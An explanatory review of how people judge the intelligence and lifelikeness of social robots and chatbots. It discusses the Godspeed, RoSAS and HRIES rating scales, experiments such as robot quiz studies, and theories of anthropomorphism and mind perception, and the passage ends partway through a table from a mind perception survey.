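# Perceived intelligence and lifelikeness in social AI: why a system can seem smart without seeming alive

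## The two judgments and how they are measured

Social AI refers to robots, chatbots and animated characters designed to interact with people as social partners. Some do a single job, such as checking guests into a hotel. Others, called companion agents, offer continuing company, like a robotic pet or a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. Current chatbots and many recent social robots generate what they say with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned to produce language from a great deal of text. People who interact with any of these systems judge how intelligent it is and how alive it seems. A system that seems more intelligent often seems more alive too, but a chatbot can answer every question well and still strike its user as a machine.

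In an American study, viewers rated one robot as more intelligent but less natural than another, which is the kind of pattern at issue here. *Measuring the Perceived Social Intelligence of Robots* (Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that 296 adults watched videos of five robots interacting with people. In one video, a PR2, a large, boxy humanoid, stacked blocks with two human partners and changed its moves when they did something unexpected. In another, a NAO, a small humanoid, did community service for shoplifting batteries and then stole more from a friend's bicycle light, which caused a crash. The PR2 averaged 18.97 and the NAO 15.33 on a scale of perceived intelligence that runs from 5 to 25. On a scale of "naturalness", with items such as fake/natural, the PR2 averaged 11.38 and the NAO 13.08. The comparison is imperfect because the robots differed in body, task and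 honesty, and because naturalness is closely related to lifelikeness but not the same.

Perceived intelligence is how competent, knowledgeable and sensible people judge a system to be, whatever its real ability. Lifelikeness is how much a system seems to people like a living thing rather than a mechanism. Researchers usually call it perceived animacy and most often measure it with a rating scale named "animacy".

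Lifelikeness is different from human likeness, though the two are easily confused. A goldfish is plainly alive but looks nothing like a person, and nobody takes a mannequin for a living thing despite its human shape. Human likeness is part of the wider subject of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human form, traits or mental states to something that is not human. It is also the horizontal axis of the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that liking for a figure rises with its human likeness, drops sharply just short of full likeness and then recovers.

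Perceived feeling is distinct from both perceived intelligence and lifelikeness. A houseplant is alive, for example, but few owners believe it can suffer. Psychologists call the ascription of mental capacities to another being or thing mind perception. Surveys in that field distinguish agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and exercise self-control, from experience, the perceived capacity to feel pain, pleasure or fear. Agency is close to perceived intelligence. Neither agency nor experience corresponds exactly to lifelikeness, although people who think a thing can feel will presumably tend to think it is alive.

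These ratings record people's impressions and don't show whether a system is alive or conscious. Someone could give a robot with no inner life 5 out of 5 for "alive".

### The Godspeed questionnaires

Much of the evidence comes from one set of rating scales, called Godspeed. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, wrote that robot engineers tended to make up their own questionnaires, so results from different laboratories could not be compared. They adapted existing items into five short scales, one for each concept in the title. Tusseyeva, Sandygulova and Rubagotti (2024), in *Perceived Intelligence in Human–Robot Interaction*, describe Godspeed as the most common measure of perceived intelligence in robots, and 14 of the 25 experiments in their review used it.

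The items are semantic differentials. A respondent sees two opposed words at the ends of a row of numbers from 1 to 5, such as "dead" on the left and "alive" on the right, and marks the number that best fits the robot. The usual alternative, a Likert item, is a statement or single word with a scale of agreement beside it. The score for a concept is the simple average of its items.

The perceived intelligence scale has five pairs of adjectives: incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent and foolish/sensible. They come from an older scale for intellectual evaluation by the psychologists Warner and Sugarman. "Responsible" and "sensible" describe character as much as intellectual ability, so misconduct such as stealing batteries may affect a robot's score.

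The animacy scale has six word pairs: dead/alive, stagnant/lively, mechanical/organic, artificial/lifelike, inert/interactive and apathetic/responsive. Bartneck and colleagues expanded them from four items in an earlier robot study: lifelike, machine-like, interactive and responsive. Their account of what people mean by "alive" starts from Jean Piaget's observation that children first think everything that moves is alive, then only things that move on their own, and finally only things that breathe and grow. The six pairs mix these criteria, since "lively", "interactive" and "responsive" describe activity, while "organic" and "alive" describe the kind of thing that is active.

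An LLM chatbot is a hard case for such a mixture because it responds to everything but has no body. The table gives invented ratings for a chatbot and a robotic cat that purrs and breathes convincingly but ignores its owner.

| Animacy item (1 to 5) | Chatbot | Robotic cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dead / alive | 2 | 4 |
| Stagnant / lively | 3 | 4 |
| Mechanical / organic | 1 | 3 |
| Artificial / lifelike | 2 | 4 |
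| Inert / interactive | 5 | 2 |
| Apathetic / responsive | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The respondent thinks the cat is nearly alive and the chatbot is a very attentive machine. Yet both systems score 3.0, the middle of the scale, so a reader who saw only these averages would conclude that people found them equally lifelike.

The average can also mislead about change. Suppose an earlier, slower version of the chatbot had scored 3 on "interactive" and 3 on "responsive", with the same scores on everything else. Faster replies would have raised its animacy average from 2.3 to 3.0 even though nobody thought the chatbot was more alive. If the faster replies also made it seem smarter, the two scales would appear to rise together.

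Whether six items belong in one average is partly a question about correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when the scores rise in perfect step, 0 when knowing one gives no straight-line help in guessing the other, and −1 when one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Cronbach's alpha uses correlations to summarise how well the items of a scale hang together. In its standardised form

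alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Bartneck and colleagues follow the usual rule that 0.7 is good enough. For perceived intelligence they list alphas of 0.75, 0.769 and 0.763 from three studies. For animacy they have a single study, with an alpha of 0.702.

That is a narrow pass, and alpha is a lenient test. For six items, an alpha of 0.70 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only 0.28, so ratings of "responsive" and "organic" could still vary quite separately. Alpha also grows with the number of items. If the six animacy pairs and the five intelligence pairs were combined into one scale, and the average correlation stayed at 0.28, alpha would be 0.81, higher than for the animacy scale alone. A respectable alpha therefore cannot show that the animacy items measure a single thing, let alone that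 animacy is distinct from perceived intelligence.

A semantic differential works properly only if its two words are real opposites. Bartneck and colleagues defend the format with an earlier finding that ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness correlated at −0.23. This is weak support, because ratings of true opposites should correlate much closer to −1. The low correlation suggests that many people find a robot somewhat humanlike and somewhat machinelike at once, which they can't record on a single scale between the two words.

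### What it means for the judgments to split

The claim that a system seems smart without seeming alive can mean several things, and researchers need different evidence for each.

A *level gap* exists when a system's average intelligence rating is higher than its average lifelikeness rating. If the invented chatbot scores 5 for competent, 5 for knowledgeable, 3 for responsible, 4 for intelligent and 4 for sensible, its intelligence average is 4.2. Its animacy average is 3.0, so the gap is 1.2 points. A level gap is the weakest evidence of a split, although it is the version of the claim that comes to mind most easily. The two averages have no common unit. A 4 between "ignorant" and "knowledgeable" doesn't measure the same quantity as a 4 between "dead" and "alive", and a respondent may readily give the first while believing that no machine could honestly be given the second. The gap also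 depends on which items are included. Dropping "interactive" and "responsive" from the chatbot's animacy score lowers that average to 2.0 and widens the gap to 2.2, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Bartneck and colleagues cautioned that scores on their scales should serve "not as absolute values, but rather as a tool for comparison", for instance between two configurations of the same robot. There is no ground truth for how lifelike a robot is, and ratings vary with people's culture, personality and experience of robots. The researchers expected the same experiment to give different results twenty years later.

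A change to the system has a *separate effect* if it moves one rating and not the other, or moves them by different amounts. Researchers compare each scale only with itself, before and after the change or between two versions of the system, as its makers intended. The most convincing result would be a change that raised one rating and lowered the other. If both ratings rise but one rises more, the units are again a problem, because half a point of intelligence and half a point of animacy may not be equal steps. If one rating does not change, its scale may not be sensitive enough to register a small shift. Bartneck and colleagues admit they do not fully know how sensitive their scales are, and they advise recruiting more participants when the expected difference is small.

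By this standard, the comparison between the PR2 and the NAO looks promising, since their ratings went in opposite directions. But they are different robots doing different things, and a proper test would change one feature of one robot.

An *imperfect correlation* means that people who rate a system as more intelligent tend to rate it as more lifelike, with many exceptions. The correlation is independent of the level gap. If every respondent rated animacy exactly two points below intelligence, the gap would be large, but the correlation would be 1.

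Two scales will correlate imperfectly even if they measure the same judgment, because every questionnaire contains noise. In standard test theory, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bartneck and colleagues take alphas of 0.702 for animacy and 0.763 for perceived intelligence from the same study, so these two scales would correlate at about 0.73 if they measured exactly the same impression. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore be no evidence that people distinguish intelligence from lifelikeness, while a correlation of 0.3 would suggest that they do.

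The correlation between the two judgments also depends on which ratings are included. Researchers can correlate many people's ratings of one robot, or they can pool ratings of many robots. If the pool ranges from a vacuum cleaner to a human being, ratings on almost any two positive adjectives will correlate, because the human being scores higher on both.

### Criticism of the scales, and the alternatives

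Bartneck and colleagues noted that the item artificial/lifelike appears in both the anthropomorphism and animacy scales. They thought this natural, since being alive is part of being human-like, but recommended that anyone using both scales check how strongly they correlate. The shared item makes it harder to distinguish lifelikeness from human likeness, but it doesn't affect the relation between animacy and perceived intelligence, whose scales have no item in common.

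Ho and MacDorman (2010) raised a more serious criticism in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*. They tried the Godspeed scales on humanlike characters and found that several of the scales correlated strongly. In a later paper, *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, they reported correlations of 0.67 to 0.89 among anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability, and doubted that the scales measured distinct concepts. Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng, in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, include perceived intelligence in the group and give a slightly different range, 0.69 to 0.89. They think the scales all measure the same concept. A 2009 experiment with the robots iCat and Robovie II had also found that animacy and perceived intelligence were correlated.

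If Spatola and colleagues are right, no Godspeed study could find a split between the two judgments, and any gap between the averages would come from the wording of the items. But high correlations have other possible causes. On nearly every Godspeed item the right-hand word is the more flattering one, so a respondent who likes a robot will tend to choose answers further to the right throughout. Barchard and colleagues favor this explanation. They note that in Ho and MacDorman's data likeability correlated about equally with anthropomorphism (0.73), animacy (0.74) and perceived intelligence (0.71), as one would expect if a general good impression were behind all of them. Barchard and colleagues' own data also provide weak evidence that scales correlate partly because they share a format. When they used a statistical program to sort the scales into four groups instead of three, one of the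 original groups split in two, largely separating semantic differentials from Likert items.

The Godspeed paper could have met some of this criticism in advance with a factor analysis, a technique that groups items according to which ones rise and fall together, but it did not report one. That omission accounts for much of the low mark in the *Godspeed scale* entry of the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction hosted by George Mason University. The database's reviewers check each questionnaire against thirteen points of good practice, and they give Godspeed 23%. The entry shows four ticks, which would make 31%, but either mark is poor. The reviewers also found no account of how items were generated and discarded, and no test of validity. The mark reflects how much good practice was documented, and the System Usability Scale, which is widely used in software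 testing, also gets 23% in the full list of the HRI Scale Database. For the present question, the missing analysis means only that Godspeed's developers never showed that respondents separate animacy from perceived intelligence in the way the questionnaire does.

Ho and MacDorman later replaced the Godspeed scales with indices of humanness, attractiveness and eeriness, which suited their interest in the uncanny valley. None of these indices measures intelligence. The humanness index includes inanimate/living and "without definite lifespan"/mortal alongside human-made/human-like, synthetic/real and mechanical/biological movement. When 1,311 students rated twelve characters, all of these items formed a single factor, so lifelikeness was not separated from human likeness. The characters were robots, computer-animated people and two real humans. Ratings of "living" and "human-like" might have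 differed more if the set had included a few animals.

The same study found another problem with paired words. Thirty volunteers sorted the characters into categories of their own and said which adjectives mattered for each category. For human characters, "living" mattered far more than "inanimate". For robots, "mortal" and its opposite also differed widely in importance. People do not seem to judge everything on a single scale from dead to alive.

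The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) is a bigger problem for the Godspeed concept of animacy. Carpinella and colleagues started with the Godspeed items, drew on psychological research into how people judge strangers, and arrived at three factors: competence, warmth and discomfort. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists "interactive" and "responsive" under competence, with "capable" and "knowledgeable", and "organic" under warmth, with "feeling" and "compassionate". The final eighteen words do not include "alive" or "lifelike". Two of the six animacy items therefore behave like measures of ability, which is the problem with the invented chatbot's score. Researchers who find that animacy and intelligence rise together on the Godspeed scales should check whether those two items account for the rise in animacy.

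RoSAS has no scale for lifelikeness. Under its standard instructions, people rate the words for "the category robots", which invites a stereotype more than an impression of one machine. The reviewers give it 85%, but Spatola and colleagues object that its factors account for only 44% of the variation in people's answers, below the recommended 60%.

Spatola and colleagues built a successor, the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES). It is the most direct test among these questionnaires because they put "intelligent" and "alive" into the same factor analysis. Each of 360 people saw a picture of one of 20 robots, from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to the humanlike Sophia, and rated it on 37 single words from "not at all" to "totally". The words they kept fell into four factors. "Intelligent" grouped with "rational", "self-reliant" and "intentional" in a factor called Agency, and "alive"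 grouped with "human-like", "real" and "natural" in a factor called Animacy. Loadings measure how strongly a word belongs to a factor. "Intelligent" loaded at 0.76 on Agency and −0.22 on Animacy, while "alive" loaded at 0.50 on Animacy and almost exactly zero on Agency.

This is decent evidence that the two words capture different judgments. The HRI Scale Database's *Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES)* (2025) entry gives the scale 92%, though it calls the scale's definition of what it measures broad. "Competent", the first item of the Godspeed intelligence scale, belonged to no factor, so the Agency score doesn't quite measure perceived intelligence as Godspeed defines it. "Interactive" also belonged to no factor, which is one more reason to doubt its place in a measure of lifelikeness. The tables for the follow-up studies list "conscious" in the Agency group, where the final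 scale has "self-reliant".

Agency and Animacy are distinct factors, but their ratings moved together in two of the follow-up studies. In one, 1,086 people rated five robots on sliders from 1 to 100, and the researchers divided them into two clusters by their answers. One cluster averaged 45 for Agency and 32 for Animacy, and the other averaged 23 and 15. Some people seem to give robots higher ratings in general. Across the whole sample, Agency was about ten points higher than Animacy, but this is a level gap and has the same weaknesses as other level gaps. In the other study, 81 students met a metre-high toy humanoid. Half of them only looked at it and judged its appearance. The rest held a scripted conversation with it while a hidden operator chose its lines. The robot made the same movements for both groups. On average, conversation raised both the Agency and Animacy ratings, accounting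 for about 7% of the variation in each, though it could presumably have made the robot seem cleverer without making it seem more alive.

Barchard and colleagues treat social intelligence as a distinct kind of intelligence. Their twenty Perceived Social Intelligence scales cover such things as whether a robot appears to recognise people, predict what they will do or adapt to how they feel. The scale for overall social competence correlated about equally with Godspeed perceived intelligence (0.62) and with naturalness (0.61). In a factor analysis of all their scales, naturalness grouped with the scales about thoughts and emotions in a factor they named Mind, and was almost unrelated to the factor they named Behavior.

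The PR2 fits this. It had the highest average of the five robots for recognising human behaviour and for adapting to it, but it tied with a robotic footstool for the lowest average in recognising human emotions. A machine that handles blocks well but doesn't recognise moods may be rated high for intelligence and low for naturalness, whereas social intelligence may be much harder to separate from lifelikeness. Five videos are too few to settle this. As Barchard and colleagues say of a similar pattern in their results, the robots with better manners may just have happened to be the ones that seemed smart.

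A scale from the University of Florida goes further by treating social intelligence as part of seeming human. Hengxuan Chi, a professor of hospitality, and colleagues developed it with data from more than 1,000 people. Neuroscience News' *What Makes Robots Feel Human?* lists its four components as human-like appearance, emotional capacity, social intelligence and self-understanding. Self-understanding, the impression that a robot has an inner life or a real personality, often got the lowest score. The scale has a 92% rating in the database and may serve hotels well, but its total score can't show a split between seeming smart and seeming alive, because a robot that seems more socially intelligent scores higher on human likeness by definition. Only the component scores could show one quality exceeding another, and the low scores for self-understanding are again a level gap.

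Researchers designed these scales for robots or animated characters, and a few of the items assume a body. Godspeed anthropomorphism includes moving rigidly/moving elegantly, and Ho and MacDorman's humanness index includes mechanical/biological movement; neither pair applies to a text chatbot. The Partner Modelling Questionnaire, by Doyle and colleagues, covers speech interfaces, so it is closer to conversation without a body. It has separate scales for competence and dependability, for human-likeness in communication, and for flexibility. Doyle and colleagues thus treat sounding competent and sounding human as different things in a voice assistant, but they include no scale for sounding alive.

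## Explanations for why the judgments differ

There are at least five possible explanations for why a machine might seem smart without seeming alive. Four are about how people judge machines, and the fifth is that the difference comes from the questionnaires. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about the effects of improving a machine's answers, movements or manner. The opposing view is that intelligent behaviour is itself a sign of life, so judgments of intelligence and lifelikeness should mostly rise together.

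### Separate cues

People may use different evidence for each judgment. They judge intelligence by what a system says or achieves and whether it gets things right, but lifelikeness by whether it moves of its own accord, how promptly it reacts and whether it has a convincing face. A chatbot gives them plenty of good answers but almost nothing to look at, so they rate it high on intelligence and low on lifelikeness.

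*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research relevant to both perceived intelligence and lifelikeness. Simple patterns of motion can make even geometric shapes look animate, as when a triangle chases a circle across a screen. People have treated language as evidence of thought for much longer. René Descartes held that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. A chatbot uses language but doesn't move, which may be why it can seem intelligent without seeming alive.

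If this explanation is right, giving a system better answers without changing its movements or timing should raise its perceived intelligence but not its lifelikeness, while livelier movement with the same answers should make it seem more alive but no more intelligent. The two judgments probably aren't fully independent, because some cues affect both. People who watch the moving shapes also see pursuit and escape, which imply goals, and a quick, relevant reply seems both responsive and clever.

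### Two senses of humanness

In *Dehumanization*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2006) sought to explain how people come to see others as less than human. He distinguishes two senses of humanness that people can deny to others. *Uniquely human* traits separate people from animals, such as reason, refinement, self-control and morality. *Human nature* consists of traits typical of people, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and drive, whether or not other species share them, just as wings are central to being a bird although bats and bees have them too. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of a trait that people consider uniquely human but not part of human nature, and curiosity as an example of the opposite.

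Haslam and colleagues asked people to rate personality traits on both kinds of humanness, human nature and human uniqueness. In three studies, the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. People saw human nature traits as inborn, universal and deep-rooted, and uniquely human traits as acquired.

Haslam argues that someone who seems to lack uniquely human traits resembles an animal, while someone who seems to lack human nature resembles a machine in being inert, cold and rigid. In a test of quick mental associations, Loughnan and Haslam found that people linked artists with animals and businesspeople with automata. They also linked uniquely human traits more closely with automata than with animals. A robot that reasons well and behaves politely is therefore acquiring traits that people already associate with machines, and it would need warmth and emotion to stop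 seeming like one. Since animals have much of what Haslam calls human nature, this could explain why a clever machine seems less alive than a dog. It does not explain why trees seem alive, since they are neither warm nor curious.

*Dimensions of Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Strasser and Bartneck, 2014) applied the idea to a NAO robot. In New Zealand, 35 people each hosted a short quiz based on the television show *Jeopardy!*, reading five clues to the robot while a hidden operator supplied its replies. Depending on the participant, the robot either answered everything correctly or gave wrong but reasonable answers taken from the mistakes of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. The researchers also varied how the robot reacted to being told whether it was right. The emotional robot said "Yippee" and raised its hands when right, and said "Ohh" and hung its head when wrong. The unemotional robot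 said "OK" and moved its hands at random, so that it would be about as active as the emotional one.

| Average rating | Wrong answers | Right answers | Unemotional | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 4.24 | 3.59 | 3.80 |
| Humanlikeness (1 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.09 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| Uniquely human traits (1 to 7) | 2.82 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 2.92 |
| Human nature traits (1 to 7) | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.08 | 2.77 |

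Right answers significantly raised perceived intelligence but no other rating. Emotional reactions significantly raised humanlikeness and human nature traits, but not perceived intelligence. Because each factor affected different judgments, this is much better evidence that the judgments are separate than any gap between their scores. The main weakness is that humanlikeness is not the same as lifelikeness, although the humanlikeness scale, from Ho and MacDorman, includes the pair inanimate/living. The experiment was also small, with about nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of right answers on humanlikeness.

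Contrary to one of the predictions, right answers had no significant effect on the uniquely human traits. The choice of traits may explain this, since the list included "humble", "polite", "conservative" and "rude" but no word for intelligence. A robot that knows a lot about the European Union need not seem humble. The two sets of traits also had a correlation of 0.55, so people distinguished them less than Haslam's studies of personality would suggest.

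Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues ran a similar quiz in Japan with 40 students and a robot called Robovie R2 (*Model of dual anthropomorphism*). Emotional reactions again raised the robot's ratings on human nature traits, from 3.11 to 3.70, but this time humanlikeness did not change significantly. This is disappointing for the theory because humanlikeness was the more informative measure. A robot that cheers when it wins is almost bound to be rated more "fun-loving", which is one of the human nature traits.

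Haslam's distinction would not help explain the difference if a cold, clever machine seemed just as alive as a warm one. It is also unclear where self-direction belongs. Zlotowski and colleagues equate uniquely human traits with agency in the mind perception sense, but Haslam counts a person's own will and initiative as part of human nature. A robot that acts on its own initiative might therefore seem more lifelike without showing any emotion.

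### Knowing what the thing is

People know that robots are manufactured. This doesn't stop them from seeing a robot as intelligent, since they are used to machines that calculate and play chess, but it seems to rule out its being alive. Someone who reasons this way will rate a robot as more intelligent when its performance improves, without rating it as more alive.

In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) discuss two studies that support this account. Andrea Guzman, a communication researcher, found that people use many criteria to distinguish humans from computers. Machines might eventually meet some of them, such as intelligence, autonomy and even emotion. Others, such as origin, naturalness and having a soul, give people grounds for not counting a machine as human, whatever it does. In a study by Autumn Edwards, people who sorted humans, animals and robots into two groups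 typically put humans with animals, so they can't have been sorting by conversational ability. Children divide the living from the non-living less clearly and often place robots somewhere in between.

The strict form of this explanation implies that changing a machine's behaviour will not make it seem more alive as long as people know what it is. Only changing that belief would, for instance if they learned that a person was speaking through the robot. The New Zealand quiz counts against this form, because participants knew that NAO was a robot but still rated it as more humanlike when it reacted emotionally. A weaker form, in which knowledge limits how lifelike a machine can seem, is consistent with that result but much harder to refute.

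### Raised expectations

Intelligence may make a system seem less lifelike by raising people's expectations of the rest of its behavior. People don't mind a toy robot moving stiffly, but if it also talks like a professor, the same movements may look like a defect. Some accounts of the uncanny valley are similar, except that a nearly human appearance raises the expectations.

Zlotowski and colleagues considered whether a robot that knew every answer to their hard quiz clues might have seemed too intelligent to be like a person. It did seem less humanlike than the robot that got everything wrong, but the difference was not significant. The researchers thought it more plausible that both versions of the robot appeared to understand language, because even the wrong answers made sense.

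They also suggested that intelligence makes little impression because people already expect it from robots. Similarly, Koban and Banks say that people don't expect emotion from a robot, so any sign of it may count for more than a display of logic. This mechanism differs from the raised standard, which should make a cleverer robot seem less alive. If intelligence is merely unsurprising, a cleverer robot should seem no less alive than before.

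To test for a raised standard, researchers could build a robot with two levels of intelligence and have it move stiffly or fluidly at each level. The more intelligent version should seem less lifelike when the robot moves stiffly, but the difference should shrink or disappear when it moves fluidly. Researchers could also tell some participants beforehand that the robot is a crude prototype, which should make the same robot seem more alive to them. If neither manipulation has the predicted effect, the explanation is wrong.

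### The wording of the scales

The gap may come partly from the wording of the questionnaires, since people can more easily call a machine "knowledgeable" than "organic". If wording were the only cause, better-matched items would remove the gap, and any real change in people's impression of a system would affect both scales.

Wording probably accounts for much of the level gap in published averages, but it explains the New Zealand quiz results poorly. Humanlikeness ratings in the quiz changed with emotional reactions but not with right answers, so an insensitive scale is an unlikely reason for the missing effect. Intelligence ratings showed the opposite pattern, changing with right answers but not with emotional reactions. The two scales would not have produced these results if they had merely measured a general good impression in different words.

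### Intelligence as a sign of life

Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a living person. Capraro (2026) argues in *LLMorphism* that people plausibly use a rule of thumb as a result, treating anything that produces fluent, responsive language as though it had a mind. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing faces in clouds, and think that knowing the speaker is a computer may not be enough to prevent it. Both papers discuss minds rather than life, but the minds people meet in daily life belong to living things, so an impression of a mind could easily create an impression of life too.

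On this view, better answers should make a machine seem more alive. The New Zealand quiz experiment found no such effect on humanlikeness. Zlotowski and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with an earlier experiment by Bartneck and others, in which a very simple robot's intelligence affected how many times people hit it. They suggest that intelligence may make a robot seem more lifelike without making it seem more humanlike. If so, their humanlikeness scale was the wrong measure for detecting this effect.

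Quiz answers are also a narrow sample of intelligence. Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who observe that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist, but persists with an LLM. A person applying the rule of thumb has much less evidence after five trivia questions than after an hour's conversation. The opposing view may therefore be stronger for current chatbots than experiments with older robots suggest.

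Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued from people's behaviour that they treat computers and other media much as they treat other people. Reeves and Nass called this the media equation, and the associated research programme is known as "computers are social actors". In one experiment, Nass and colleagues asked people to rate a computer's performance. People gave higher ratings when they answered on that computer than on a different one, as though they were being polite to it.

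Nass and Youngme Moon argued that such behaviour doesn't depend on thinking of the computer as humanlike. Their participants were adults with experience of computers, and they denied seeing computers that way when asked. On this account, social cues trigger social habits, so someone could regularly thank a chatbot without ever considering whether it is alive. An "alive" rating might then be an opinion that respondents form only because they are asked for one.

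Złotowski and colleagues challenge this with a result from their Japanese experiment. After the quiz, Robovie itself asked each participant to rate its performance from 1 to 100. It always got three answers right and two wrong, yet its average rating was 72.6 when it reacted emotionally and 63.9 when it did not. The researchers infer that social treatment does depend on how humanlike a machine seems. But Nass and Moon could reply that emotional reactions are just another social cue. People may also rate a robot more generously when it is better company.

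### Treating a machine as minded and denying that it has a mind

People may respond to computers in two ways, which would help explain why they are polite to them. Implicit reactions are fast and automatic and show in what a person does. Explicit responses are what the person says about the machine, sometimes after thinking it over. The two can disagree, so someone may comfort a robot and then sincerely deny that it has a mind. People may also hide what they think because they are embarrassed to attribute feelings to a gadget.

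The Japanese experiment was an attempt to separate the two. Before the questionnaires, the researchers told half the participants that they would have to explain their answers afterwards, to encourage them to reflect, and told the rest that their answers were anonymous. As an indirect measure, participants saw a robot for a tenth of a second and then had half a second to classify a silhouette as a human or an object. The researchers expected the robot's emotional reactions to affect both kinds of measure, and the demand for explanations to affect only the questionnaires. The demand for explanations affected neither, and the emotional reactions had no detectable effect on the silhouette task.

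Participants who did not expect to explain themselves rated the robot's performance higher when they saw more human nature in it, but the two ratings were unrelated among those who did expect to. Złotowski and colleagues therefore proposed a dual model, in which people form an automatic impression of a robot and report it even on questionnaires, unless they have a reason to stop and think. The model is a guess, because they devised it after seeing the results, each group had only 20 people, and they did not test whether the relation differed between the groups. If it is right, a quick rating of how alive a system seems may reflect an impression, while a careful one may reflect the knowledge that it is a machine.

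Koban and Banks draw a related distinction between seeing mental capacities in a robot and explicitly saying that it has a mind. They reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 people watched or met the same humanoid robot, controlled by a hidden operator. Participants rated the robot's mental capacities from 1 to 7, then answered yes or no when asked whether it had a mind. About half said yes, which is hard to reconcile with the older idea that adults uniformly deny minds to machines.

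Across the six studies, average ratings of the robot's basic abilities, such as moving on its own, ranged from 4.6 to 5.5, while those of its feelings ranged from 2.6 to 3.7. Yet ratings of feelings better predicted whether people said the robot had a mind. With the other ratings held constant, each additional point for feelings multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.76, compared with 1.40 for basic abilities. Ratings of social and moral judgment made no significant difference. Presumably many people thought the robot could perceive and act but still denied that it had a mind. This is consistent with Haslam's account, in which emotion is what machines most conspicuously lack. But people who had already decided that the robot had a mind may have raised their ratings of its feelings to match. All the answers also came from questionnaires, which did not measure implicit reactions.

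### Loneliness and other motives

The same companion agent may strike one user as nearly alive and another as a gadget. The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007, is an attempt to explain such differences. Its factors are:

- *Elicited agent knowledge*: people know more about human beings than about most other things, so they readily use that knowledge to interpret something unfamiliar, especially if it looks or sounds human.
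- *Effectance motivation*: people want to understand and predict what is around them, and attributing moods and intentions to an erratic machine is one way to do so.
- *Sociality motivation*: people want company, and those who lack it among humans may look for it elsewhere.

Lonely users should therefore anthropomorphise a companion agent more than other people do. But the theory in this form doesn't imply that they will find it more alive without also finding it more intelligent. That would require a further claim about which mental qualities each motive makes people care about.

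In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) tested such a claim with countries instead of machines. In one experiment, 224 Americans imagined working for a government agency that dealt with an enemy country. They divided $100 million between task forces that would assess the country's capacity for planned and purposeful action and others that would assess its capacity for emotions and feelings. Both groups of participants gave more to the study of planned action, but those whose goal was to befriend the country gave $40 million to the study of feelings, compared with $34 million from those whose goal was to predict its actions.

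If the same shift occurs with machines, a lonely user will pay more attention to signs of feeling, and may find a companion agent more alive but no cleverer. A user who mainly wants to know what the agent will do next will be more interested in its plans. These predictions extrapolate a long way from a small difference in imaginary spending. The experiment measured what people wanted to know about, not what they believed, and Waytz and Young note that in earlier research the two motives had similar effects on attributions of planning and feeling. A better test would compare ratings from lonely and less lonely people meeting the same agent for the first time. If the lonely group found it no more lifelike, that would cast doubt on both this explanation and the three-factor theory.

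### The predictions compared

An experiment that improves only a system's answers would be especially informative. If people treat intelligence as a sign of life, better answers should make the system seem more alive, but not if people judge intelligence and lifelikeness from separate cues.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cues | Better answers raise only perceived intelligence; livelier movement raises only lifelikeness | Better answers alone make a system seem more alive |
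| Two senses of humanness | Warmth and emotion raise lifelikeness more than reasoning does | A cold, clever machine seems as alive as a warm one |
| Category knowledge | Lifelikeness stays low until people change their minds about what the thing is | Behaviour alone makes a known machine seem much more alive |
| Raised expectations | A stiff robot seems less alive when it is cleverer | Expectations make no difference to lifelikeness |
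| Wording of the scales | Better-matched items remove the gap | The ratings still move separately with better items |
| Intelligence as a sign of life (opposing view) | Better answers raise both ratings | Better answers raise only perceived intelligence |

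## Surveys of the minds people see in machines

Surveys can't test most of these predictions because researchers don't change anything about the machine. Surveys can still show where people place machines relative to animals, other people and ordinary objects. Respondents typically look at a picture, read a sentence or two and rate how capable the thing is of planning, remembering, feeling pain and so on. The surveys below included no question about how alive it seems. Their closest measure of lifelikeness is perceived experience. For most of them, the closest measure of intelligence is perceived agency, though agency and intelligence are not very similar.

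### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, derived two dimensions, agency and experience, from 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans, including a seven-week-old fetus and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet that responded to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain. The respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity.

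The researchers averaged the answers to give every character a score on each of eighteen capacities, then calculated how closely the capacities went together across the characters. A factor analysis of these correlations produced two factors. Eleven capacities belonged mainly to the one they called Experience, and seven to the one they called Agency. Some of the loadings were:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
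|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
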